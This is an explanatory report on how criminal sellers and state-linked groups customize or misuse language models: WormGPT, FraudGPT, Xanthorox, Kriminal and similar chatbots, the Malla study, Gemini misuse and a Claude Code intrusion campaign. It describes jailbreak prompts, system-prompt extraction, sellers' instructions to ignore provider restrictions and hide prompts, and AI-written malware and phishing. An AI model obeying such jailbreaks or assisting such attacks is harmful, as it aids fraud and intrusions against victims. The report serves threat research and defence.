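# How Criminals and State-Linked Groups Have Customized Open AI Models

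## The ways a model can be customized

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Its behavior depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Most people use such models through a company's website or app and never change the parameters. Since 2023, sellers on underground forums have offered chatbots for crime under names such as WormGPT, which raises the question of what those sellers made.

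When an attacker is said to have "built an AI," they may have only added a paragraph of instructions to another company's chatbot, or they may have run a cluster of processors for weeks to train a new model. Training a model costs far more and takes far more skill, but a customer looking at the chat window may see no difference. This report calls a group state-linked when a named investigator attributes it to a government, its contractors or its affiliates, and the label is only as certain as the investigator's stated confidence.

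### Open weights

A developer can keep a model's weights private, give some users limited access, or let anyone download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls models with publicly available weights "open-weight" and notes that nobody can recall the weights after release. Anyone with a copy can alter the model and run it on a private or rented computer. "Open source" is a stricter term. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that it also requires the training data and code, which most open-weight developers do not publish. The distinction matters little for customization because the weights are enough to modify a model.

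Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, where the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. Open-weight models generally have no such central monitoring, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can easily disable any filters that come with the download. Users who choose an open-weight model also give up little capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

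### Instructions, wrappers and uncensored models

The easiest way to customize a model is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before a user's messages. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of telling a chatbot to always respond in the style of a pirate. The instructions are in ordinary language, and the only skill involved is writing them clearly. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that a simple prompt can fit one pretrained model to many applications without updating its parameters. The customization therefore ends when the prompt is removed.

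A jailbreak is also just input, written to get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Copying a published jailbreak takes almost no ingenuity, though finding a new one may. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, rightly separates jailbreaking, which bypasses safeguards, from fine-tuning, which trains the model on new data. A "jailbroken model" is therefore not a new model, though people sometimes speak of it as one.

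A wrapper is a product that passes users' requests to someone else's model, usually with an added system prompt and a new name. Many legitimate products are wrappers. A homework-help site, for example, might forward each question to a commercial model with an instruction to explain every step to a ten-year-old. Its owner needs some web programming, a way to take payments and an account with the model's supplier, whose computers run the model. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Malla*, a study of 212 malicious AI services and projects, that sellers who wrap an existing model don't have to collect data or train a model themselves.

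An uncensored model is an open-weight model whose parameters someone has changed so that it seldom refuses. Users don't have to make this change themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Running one takes suitable hardware, from one graphics processor (GPU) for a small model to several for a large one, and some familiarity with the software.

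Some researchers use "uncensored" more broadly. Lin and colleagues apply it to any model that answers freely without filtering, including two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which customers could reach only through OpenAI's service. A chatbot may therefore be "uncensored" in this sense without using downloaded weights or an altered model.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example inputs and the outputs it should imitate. For instance, a training example could pair the question "A baker fills 7 boxes with 6 rolls each and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls are there?" with the worked answer "7 × 6 = 42, and 42 + 5 = 47."

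Training then raises the probability that the model gives to this answer. Let x be the question, y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the answer, and θ the parameters. The standard loss, the quantity that training drives down, appears in a Georgia Tech lecture in a compact form that expands to:

L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model, with its current parameters, gives to the next token of the example answer. Suppose the answer had only three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole answer would have probability 0.2, and the loss would be 1.61. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the answer's probability rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26. Lambert explains that the sum normally excludes the question, so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users ask.

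Nothing in this formula checks that 47 is correct. Had the example said 48, the same procedure would have taught the model 48.

Fine-tuning takes little computing power by the standards of the field. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about training on one to eight GPUs, reports a run on a few hundred worked solutions. In 313 steps, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307, and the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. De Gregorio also notes that fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than training the original model. Good examples are often harder to get than the computing power. One shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For instance, the stronger model could solve a thousand problems like the baker's, and its solutions would serve as the examples. Verma stresses that a model trained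 only to imitate can at best match whoever or whatever wrote the answers.

### Outcome-based reinforcement learning

Outcome-based reinforcement learning does without the worked answer. The trainer supplies questions and a verifier, which is a test, program or judge that scores whether an attempt succeeded. For the baker's problem, a few lines of code that compare the model's final number with 47 would do. The model writes its own attempts, the verifier scores them, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts likelier. In symbols, the aim is to maximize

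J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a question from the training set, y is an attempt that the model itself writes, r is the score, and E stands for the average over questions and attempts. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, J is simply the model's success rate. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out the same objective with scores of +1 and −1, and makes explicit that every token in an attempt receives the same score. A sensible first line of working therefore loses credit if the last line goes wrong.

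A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model try each question several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose the model tries the baker's problem eight times. It gets the right answer, 47, twice, and answers 42 six times because it leaves out the leftover rolls. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm rescales these differences, then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. The model is never shown a solution, and it may find a method that no example would have contained.

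In Verma's small-scale measurements, this training mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

Costs vary widely because the model must write a complete attempt before the verifier can score it. At the small end, in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four H100 GPUs, with a limit of 24 hours per experiment. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) put the cost of several published training runs on 32-billion-parameter models at roughly $10,000 to $20,000 each. Large developers spend far more. Lambert cites 147,000 GPU hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight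 reasoning model, and four weeks on 200 GPUs for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

An individual with some money can therefore afford a small run. It still takes more skill than fine-tuning, partly because a verifier can measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some early success

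If all eight attempts at the baker's problem fail, each one scores exactly the group's average, so none is favored and the group does not change the parameters. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes succeeding before training starts.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of producing a success to learn from. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance drops to 0.8%, so it takes about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one group that contains a success. Problems the model always solves are as useless for training as problems it never solves, because all eight attempts get the same score.

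Verma's first serious run failed this way, with the reward staying at exactly zero for 156 steps. Prakash and Buvanesh studied the problem under controlled conditions by asking a model to find the path from the center of a star-shaped network to the tip of a given branch. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found a correct path, and all four reinforcement learning methods finished at zero, even though three of them included features that should have helped when rewards are scarce. All four methods worked on a star with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

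Mixing in puzzles of intermediate size, with five branches of five nodes, eventually let the model solve the large ones. Other easy puzzles did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that worked only on them. This was one small model on one kind of puzzle, so 20% is not a general threshold, but the zero-reward barrier follows from the mathematics and would apply to any task. Another common remedy is to start with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, so that some of the model's attempts succeed. According to Verma, DeepSeek R1's developers began that way.

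### Feedback loops that leave the parameters alone

A model can also get better results while its parameters stay fixed. Suppose it answers 42, a checking program reports an error, and the model tries again and reaches 47. This is a run-time feedback loop. The model tests and revises its output without being trained, so in a new conversation it is as likely to answer 42 as it was before.

More elaborate loops keep notes, and these can look very much like training even though the model's parameters don't change. Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team built one modeled on the training method GRPO. The model attempts each problem five times and receives scores. It then writes in plain language why the better attempts succeeded, and the software adds those lessons to later prompts. After three rounds on 100 mathematics problems, which cost about $18, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus on the AIME 2025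 mathematics competition rose from 67.9% to 73.3%.

*Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) describes a related design in which a second model reads the feedback and rewrites the first model's context, meaning the text it works from. The word "training" in such a title can mislead someone skimming for evidence, because what persists is text that a person can read and inspect, as *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) points out. A practical test would be to remove the stored notes, which should make the improvement disappear. With reinforcement learning, by contrast, the change is in the model's weights.

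### What would count as evidence

Lin and colleagues identified the models behind criminal services by reading source code, monitoring network traffic and examining the pages of hosting platforms. In one case, the traffic contained the name of a commercial model. For three services, they also trained a classifier to guess which of six candidate models had generated a response. Its precision and recall were both 0.87 in testing.

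These methods are good at exposing a wrapper but provide weaker evidence about training. This kind of classifier can only pick from its list of candidates, and a match with a known model doesn't show whether someone has since fine-tuned it. If the attacker runs the model on private machines, there may be no traffic to a supplier to observe, and De Gregorio warns that tracing malicious activity to a particular open-weight model is difficult.

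With a recovered weight file, an investigator could determine whether the parameters differ from those of a known model. Because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the parameters, the investigator would also need training records, or a credible account from someone who took part, to tell which was used. A seller's advertisement is poor evidence for any of the forms of customization below.

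| Form | Parameters | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or jailbreak | Unchanged | The text itself, from source code, chat logs or the supplier's records |
| Wrapper | Unchanged | Code, traffic or account records showing that requests go to someone else's model |
| Uncensored model | Changed, often by someone else | A weight file that matches a published uncensored model, or server records that identify one |
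| Supervised fine-tuning | Changed | Altered weights, plus the example answers or logs of training on them |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | Changed | Altered weights, plus a verifier and logs showing that scores on the model's own attempts drove the updates |
| Run-time feedback loop | Unchanged | Code that returns test results to the model, with identical weights before and after |

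## WormGPT, FraudGPT and other criminal chatbots

WormGPT went on sale in the summer of 2023 as a ChatGPT for criminals. It lasted about two months, but sellers still put its name on unrelated products. Buyers of such chatbots seldom get proof of which model they are using, and several investigators have worked hard to identify the models.

### WormGPT

A man calling himself "Last" sold WormGPT on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a busy trade in cybercrime tools. Development began in February 2023, followed by the first announcement in March and the public release in June, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), an investigation for the security company Cato Networks. Last had already been selling a data-stealing program called Arctic Stealer since August 2022, according to journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2023). His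 launch post for WormGPT promised an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff." A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

In July 2023 Daniel Kelley of SlashNext, another security company, asked WormGPT for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice. Kelley found the result unsettling and very persuasive. The test showed that WormGPT was a working product that would write a scam email, but it couldn't show which model was behind it, because many models could have written that email.

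On August 8, 2023, Krebs published an article that traced Last's old usernames to WormGPT's developer, Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who agreed to an interview. Morais said about 200 customers had paid so far and he had done only 30 to 35 percent of the work himself. He also said WormGPT had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. GPT-J is an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021.

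Reporters at the time repeated a claim that WormGPT's makers had trained it on malware-related data. Morais encouraged the idea, telling Krebs that the dataset was enormous and calling it "the game changer," but he would not discuss where the underlying models came from. In the same interview he conceded that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI."

The claim could still be true. Fine-tuning a model of that size is cheap, and GPT-J was a plain text predictor that needed some adaptation to behave like a chatbot. But EleutherAI had never trained GPT-J to refuse requests, so a seller could truthfully call it uncensored without changing any parameters. Nobody has published WormGPT's weights, training data or training logs, and Morais's statement is the only evidence that it was built on GPT-J.

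By the time of the interview, Morais was trying to make the product respectable. He said the team had blocked questions about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime, and was working to block invoice scams. Krebs noted that Last was meanwhile assuring forum members that WormGPT would write malware nearly every antivirus program would miss. The project shut down on the day the article appeared, and Simonovich reports that its makers blamed the media attention. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the same reason.

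WormGPT kept receiving payments after it shut down. Lin and colleagues found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that it used for payments, and counted 84 incoming transactions between July 20 and September 12, 2023, the last of them five weeks after the shutdown. The researchers had also paid through WormGPT's website, which promised to email access automatically, but they received nothing. Other buyers made the same complaint on the forums. The website was still online in June 2024, and it is unclear who was running it by then.

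Lin and colleagues put WormGPT's revenue from those payments at $28,325, but that figure looks wrong. They value the 0.2414 bitcoin the addresses received at $26,783 and the 2.41 ether at $1,542. This implies a bitcoin price of about $111,000, when bitcoin was trading at around $25,000 to $30,000. Both dollar amounts are very close to the price of a single coin in mid-October 2023, when the researchers finished collecting listings. They seem to have added up the coin prices without multiplying by the number of coins. If so, the actual revenue was about $10,200. The average ether payment would also rise from $27, which would not have bought any WormGPT subscription, to $65, roughly the lowest price for a month's subscription.

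### FraudGPT

FraudGPT appeared in July 2023 at about €90 a month, with a longer list of promises. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reproduces its advertisement, which lists some 25 items, including undetectable malware, phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords), millions of sample phishing emails and more than 6,220 source code references for malware. Several items, such as page hosting and a tool for checking stolen card numbers, have little to do with a language model.

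Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, tried to buy FraudGPT. Its researchers contacted the seller, CanadianKingpin12, on the messaging app Telegram, and after long negotiations he gave them a username and password for the FraudGPT site that didn't work. He then asked them to send cryptocurrency for a software "crack" to get past the login page, and Talos concluded that he had no working product. Other would-be customers reported the same experience. Lin and colleagues also paid on a FraudGPT site and got no access.

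Two research teams tried to buy FraudGPT, and neither received a chatbot. They may have dealt with a swindler who falsely claimed to sell someone else's product, but no investigator cited here has reported examining a working copy, so the underlying model can't be identified. FraudGPT may never have existed. The same Talos article nonetheless lists it among the models that criminals have "developed," repeating an advertising claim as fact.

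Sophos (2023), a security company that follows criminal forums, found that some users were skeptical of language models and even concerned about them. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Chester Wisniewski of Sophos describes scammers who make their money from would-be scammers, especially beginners who depend on other people's tools. Fraudulent chatbots suit this kind of scam because cheated buyers are unlikely to go to the police.

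### The Malla study

Lin and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out what the advertised services really were. They use the word "Malla" for a malicious application built on a large language model. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 30, 2022 to October 12, 2023, and used 145 keywords to search for offers of language models. GPT-4 filtered the results first, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. This left 25 listings, which advertised 14 services from 11 vendors.

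The researchers then tried to obtain all 14 products, always asking for a free sample before offering money. They obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by purchase. The vendors of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and delivered nothing. The vendor of DarkBERT grew suspicious when the researchers asked about its performance, and turned them away. They did not obtain DarkBARD either.

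These failures matter for the question of custom models because the team doesn't give a technical basis for any of the five services it couldn't obtain. A seller who had really trained a model might be choosier about customers than one reselling ChatGPT, so the nine samples could make the market look less sophisticated than it was. But complaints on the forums suggest that the team may have failed because the services were scams, as buyers had reported scams involving four of the five.

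Of the 212 services Lin and colleagues counted, 14 were commercial and 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can set up a chatbot by choosing a model and writing instructions for it. The researchers found 749 candidates by keyword, narrowed these to 571 whose names or descriptions suggested bad intentions, and sent each one a set of malicious requests. They counted a chatbot if at least one of three answers to a request contained usable malicious content. Poe hosted 125 of these chatbots and FlowGPT hosted 73. People could find them without visiting an underground market, and those on FlowGPT had an average of about 10,600 uses each.

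The table below shows the results for the nine services the researchers obtained. The last column gives the share of answers to malware requests that included compilable code, meaning code that a computer could turn into a program.

| Service | Price | Underlying model | Basis for the identification | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not named; relied on a jailbreak | None given | 29% |
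| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not named; relied on a jailbreak | None given | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Hosting page | 5% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic | 22% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | Source code | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | Source code | 52% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5, probably | Traffic and classifier | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, probably | Seller's claim and classifier | 65% |
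| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, probably | Download link and classifier | 21% |

GPT-3.5, like the two Davinci models, ran on OpenAI's servers. Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored is a downloadable model that someone else had already altered. The free chatbots used four more models: GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model that its makers had fine-tuned on sexual and other adult material. Outsiders could download only two of the eight models. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots.

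### Identifying the model behind a service

Researchers could easily see which models some of the products used. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code that contained calls to OpenAI's models. Poe and FlowGPT display the model on each chatbot's page. BadGPT ran on a website, so the researchers watched the traffic between their browser and its server.

The models behind DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT were harder to identify, because the visible traffic went only to the seller's own server and what that server did next was hidden. DarkGPT's chat window displayed a claim that it ran on Davinci-003, a label in EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name of GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT's public code repository linked to the Luna download. But a seller can write anything in a chat window, and a label in the traffic may be out of date or false.

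The researchers therefore used their classifier for these three services. They sent 20 malware requests to each of the six candidate models, six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and collected 15,114 answers. They converted the text and code of each answer into lists of numbers and trained a neural network on them to tell the six models apart. Its predictions for the three services matched the clues.

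Agreement between two imperfect methods is stronger evidence than either alone, but it can't rule out fine-tuning. GPT-J was among the six candidates, so the method could have tested Morais's account of WormGPT if Lin and colleagues had received a sample from the service. They call WormGPT a fine-tuned service in a passage on prices, but they had no copy to base this on.

On January 4, 2024, OpenAI retired both Davinci models, and Lin and colleagues attribute the end of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT to that decision. This suggests that the three services depended on OpenAI, because a seller with a private copy of a model would have carried on. By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked.

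### What the buyers got

Most of the products were existing models given a jailbreak prompt and a new name. Lin and colleagues collected 182 different jailbreak prompts. Three came from commercial services and 127 from free chatbots that displayed their instructions openly. They recovered the other 52 by asking chatbots with hidden instructions to repeat them. To check that the recovered text was genuine, they tried the same request on the 143 chatbots whose instructions they could already read, and it worked 93% of the time.

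EscapeGPT's instructions closely resembled a jailbreak that had already been published, and free public jailbreaks could produce answers very similar to those from the paid services. Price was not a reliable guide to quality. XXXGPT, at $90 a month, produced code that compiled in 5% of its answers, compared with 57% for Evil-GPT at $10.

The researchers asked the nine services for programs that would exploit two known weaknesses in a call-center system, and set up a copy of the system to attack. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled, but none worked. Only five contained the right kind of attack, and many others just printed a description of the weakness or fetched the web page about it. Seven programs did succeed against a deliberately vulnerable training website, so the services could produce textbook attacks but had trouble with a particular target.

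The chatbots' phishing emails were unimpressive too. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognized 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 came out. The survey left out sender addresses and links, which people often rely on to spot phishing, so it tested only the writing. These results are for 2023 models, and newer models write far better code and prose. A wrapper improves whenever its supplier releases a better model, without any work by the seller.

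### WormGPT returns on Grok and Mixtral

Later sellers reused the WormGPT name for chatbots built on newer models. On October 26, 2024, a user called xzin0vich advertised a new WormGPT on BreachForums, another underground forum, and a user called keanu followed with a different one on February 25, 2025. Both chatbots ran on Telegram, where xzin0vich's channel had about 7,500 members. Simonovich gained access to both to find out whether criminals had started to train their own models.

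Simonovich's team used its own jailbreaks to make the chatbots reveal their instructions and underlying models. Answers from keanu's version named Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The team later extracted the system prompt, which assigned the model the WormGPT character and contained instructions to ignore xAI's restrictions. A few days later, the team extracted a different prompt, in which keanu had added instructions not to reveal it. Simonovich concluded that the product was a wrapper around Grok.

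Simonovich states with high confidence that xzin0vich's product ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Simonovich cites a line in the system prompt that mentions Mixtral by name, which is fairly convincing evidence, since a seller has little reason to give another model instructions about Mixtral. Simonovich also cites technical details from the chatbot that match Mixtral's design, such as the use of two "experts," or specialized parts of the network, for each token. This evidence is weaker because a language model cannot inspect its own architecture and may have guessed the details or picked them up from text.

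Unlike keanu, xzin0vich could have fine-tuned the model himself, but Cato only suspected that he did. Simonovich first writes that fine-tuning on illicit data was "likely" but in the conclusion says only "potentially." He presents no altered weights or training data, and the system prompt could explain all the behavior he reports. Cato also did not establish whether xzin0vich ran Mixtral on his own machines or rented it from a company that hosts open-weight models.

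Cato found a similar design in Nytheon AI, a service that sellers promoted on Telegram and on XSS, a Russian hacking forum. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, the service combined several legitimate models behind one interface that looked like any popular chatbot. Its system prompt, a set of text instructions, was 1,000 tokens long.

### Xanthorox

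The developer of Xanthorox made a more specific claim than the sellers of any of these chatbots. He said it used models he had built himself, ran on his own servers and sent nothing to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He announced it in October 2024 and took it to darknet forums in February 2025, presenting it as the next step after WormGPT. He charged $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for an advanced package. He also ran a YouTube channel with tutorials and described the product as a tool for ethical hacking.

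The fullest outside test of Xanthorox is *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business. Its researchers found that the chatbot wrote clear, effective malicious code, with comments and instructions for use. It was much less useful for research. Turning on internet access produced only an error message, and the chatbot did not know about fairly recent software vulnerabilities, as a model trained on the latest data for hackers should have.

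The chatbot also readily revealed its system prompt. Much of it was a jailbreak, and another part gave Xanthorox the personality of a flirtatious woman, which had no obvious criminal use. TrendAI asked why the owner of a self-hosted model would need a jailbreak when he could download a model that doesn't refuse. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it ran on, it repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. Google runs the Gemini models on its own computers and offers only a separate family, Gemma, for download, so a product that runs on Gemini cannot be self-hosted.

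Google told TrendAI that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on February 12, then described Xanthorox as a combination of several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and free open-source software. Google shut down the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox. The chatbot's description of itself would be weak evidence on its own, but Google's account is strong evidence that Xanthorox was a wrapper, because Google can see which accounts send requests to its models. Google also had no obvious reason to claim falsely that criminals were using its product.

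TrendAI inferred that Xanthorox's developer had fine-tuned a Gemini model to drop its restrictions and adopt the persona, but the evidence is inconclusive. TrendAI's researchers asked Xanthorox several times to summarize its fine-tuning data and got similar answers. Those answers contained the same information as the system prompt, which was in the model's context throughout the conversation, so the model could have produced them without any fine-tuning. In its account, Google mentions commercial models and open-source tools but no specially trained model.

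### Kriminal and the rental business

By 2026 some sellers operated openly. Kriminal has an ordinary website that appears in Google's search results, with subscriptions from $12.99 to $99 a month and a checkout page for cryptocurrency. It also advertises on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API." An API, in this case, is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model.

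ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that this description is false. The security company's researchers read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. It included a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where Kriminal's operators could top up their credit. The list described xAI's Grok as the main engine for all conversations. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models, provided Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for special tasks.

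The supplier list is strong evidence because the operators evidently wrote it for their own use, and it contradicts what they tell customers. ThreatDown also asked the chatbot which model it was, and the answer was Grok 4. The researchers rightly treat such answers as only suggestive, and the list mentions versions of Grok 3 instead. An operator may have upgraded without editing the list, or the chatbot may have been wrong about its version, but both the list and the answer point to xAI.

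Kriminal's use of Anthropic's Claude is less certain. Its code offers Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, but nothing in the code shows how the operators got access. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that two methods support the Grok finding, while only the code supports the one about Claude. The supplier gave no confirmation of the kind that Google gave for Xanthorox. SiliconANGLE reported no public statement from the model companies on whether they had acted against Kriminal's accounts.

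The month before, ThreatDown's general manager, Kendra Krause, had drawn the wider conclusion that the criminal AI market rents its intelligence instead of building its own. She was announcing the company's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), which names four storefronts (WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox) that relied on companies including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google Cloud, Cloudflare and Vercel.

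That is probably right for most of the market, but the list is not enough to prove the slogan. Cloudflare and Vercel mainly deliver websites, a service that a criminal with his own model would also need. Unlike the Kriminal investigation, the announcement doesn't match each storefront to a model. Four storefronts are also a small sample, and ThreatDown sells protection against the threat it describes.

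ReliaQuest, a security company, reviewed discussions on dark-web forums and found that most participants wanted to get more out of existing models rather than build their own. Analysts at Google, which supplies AI models, wrote that criminals "struggle to develop custom models." They also noted a black market in stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer access to a model. With a stolen key, someone running a chatbot built on another company's model can charge its use to the key's owner.

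### Luciferus and other unverified claims

Some sellers say their service runs on another company's model. The man behind the darknet service DIG AI, who goes by "Pitch," announced that it was based on "ChatGPT Turbo," according to Help Net Security's *DIG AI*. This is only the seller's claim, though it doesn't flatter his service.

On August 24, 2026, a user called Optimus_Prime advertised Luciferus on Exploit, a long-established cybercrime forum, as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos could not verify the model's size or any other claim about its performance and privacy. Sophos judged with low confidence that Luciferus ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The forum post listed prices of $35 to $75 a month, while the website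 listed $22 to $47.14.

Sophos tested the cheapest version of Luciferus by asking it for a simple program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It returned source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus accepts such requests, but not whether the code is any good.

If Sophos is right about Qwen, the seller may be running the model on computers he controls. No supplier could then close his account or fix the weakness his jailbreak relied on, which Sophos thought made Luciferus more stable than a jailbroken commercial chatbot. Running Qwen would not make him a model builder, and Sophos warned that many supposedly proprietary models are probably fine-tuned open models, system prompts or software that connects existing tools.

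Similar advertisements keep appearing faster than anyone can check them. MessiahGPT, which promises ransomware and phishing kits, turned up on BreachForums in August 2026, and Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, notes that researchers at the security company Trellix could not independently verify its claims. Unit 42 examined WormGPT 4, another service using the WormGPT name, and got it to produce a working program for encrypting a victim's files. The service costs $50 a month or $220 for life, according to TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware*. As with the original WormGPT and the fake invoice, a successful test is little evidence of who trained the model.

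Two of the sellers offer customers a custom model. Xanthorox's advanced package included custom fine-tuning, and Luciferus has a private tier, at a negotiated price, that includes training on the buyer's data. Neither TrendAI nor Sophos describes testing these offers, and there is no public evidence that a customer has received such a model.

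## Commercial models used through false pretexts and stolen accounts

Attackers can use commercial models such as Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT directly, without buying WormGPT or one of its imitators, although the model may refuse their requests and the company may close their accounts. Many get past refusals by lying about why they are asking, and some use other people's accounts to avoid losing their own. Neither method requires training a model, so anyone thinking of building a custom one has to weigh the effort against what these easier methods already provide.

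### What state-linked groups asked of Gemini

Google can see what people ask Gemini, and its investigators can sometimes connect those requests to later attacks. The table lists nine groups from Google Threat Intelligence Group's February and May 2026 reports. In the investigators' labels for these groups, "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat," and "UNC" marks a cluster of activity that analysts have not yet fully classified.

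| Group | Link to a country | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| APT42 | Iranian government-backed | Finding official email addresses, inventing personas to suit a target, translating, debugging malware |
| UNC2970 | North Korean government-backed | Researching defense and security companies, their jobs and their salaries, in order to pose as recruiters |
| APT45 | Associated with North Korea | Analyzing known vulnerabilities and checking attack code, with thousands of repetitive prompts |
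| APT31 | Based in China | Analyzing vulnerabilities and planning tests against particular US targets |
| UNC795 | Based in China | Fixing code several days a week, building an AI tool to audit code |
| Temp.HEX | Based in China | Collecting information on people in Pakistan and on separatist organizations |
| APT41 | "Likely associated" with this China-based group | Getting explanations of open-source tools, fixing and translating code |
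| UNC2814 | Associated with China | Looking for vulnerabilities in router software |
| APT27 | Associated with China | Writing software to manage a network that probably hides where attacks come from |

Groups that used a pretext usually posed as professionals. APT31 and UNC2814 posed as security specialists, who often have legitimate reasons to ask the same questions. Google reported that groups linked to North Korea used similar expert personas. Much of the other activity needed no cover story, because a job seeker might also look up salaries at a defense company, and anyone might want an email translated.

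The pretexts did not always work. UNC795 triggered Gemini's safety systems, and the model refused to create the prohibited tools the group requested. Google also disabled the accounts and other assets it had connected to the groups in its February report. The report concluded that no state-linked group had yet gained a breakthrough capability from AI.

Google states most of these links without giving a level of confidence, and outsiders largely cannot check them. "Based in China" is a weaker claim than "government-backed," although Google discusses all nine groups as state-sponsored.

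In one experiment that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in May, attackers tried an add-on for Claude containing knowledge distilled from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese platform had collected between 2010 and 2016. This came close to building a specialist model without training one, since the add-on only puts the material into the model's context. Google discusses the experiment alongside state-linked groups but does not name the group responsible or report how much the add-on helped.

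### From advice to attacks

In most of these cases, the model gave advice and a person carried out the attack. But in a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, the attackers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out much of the work. A coding agent can run commands on a computer as well as suggest them. The attackers tried to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

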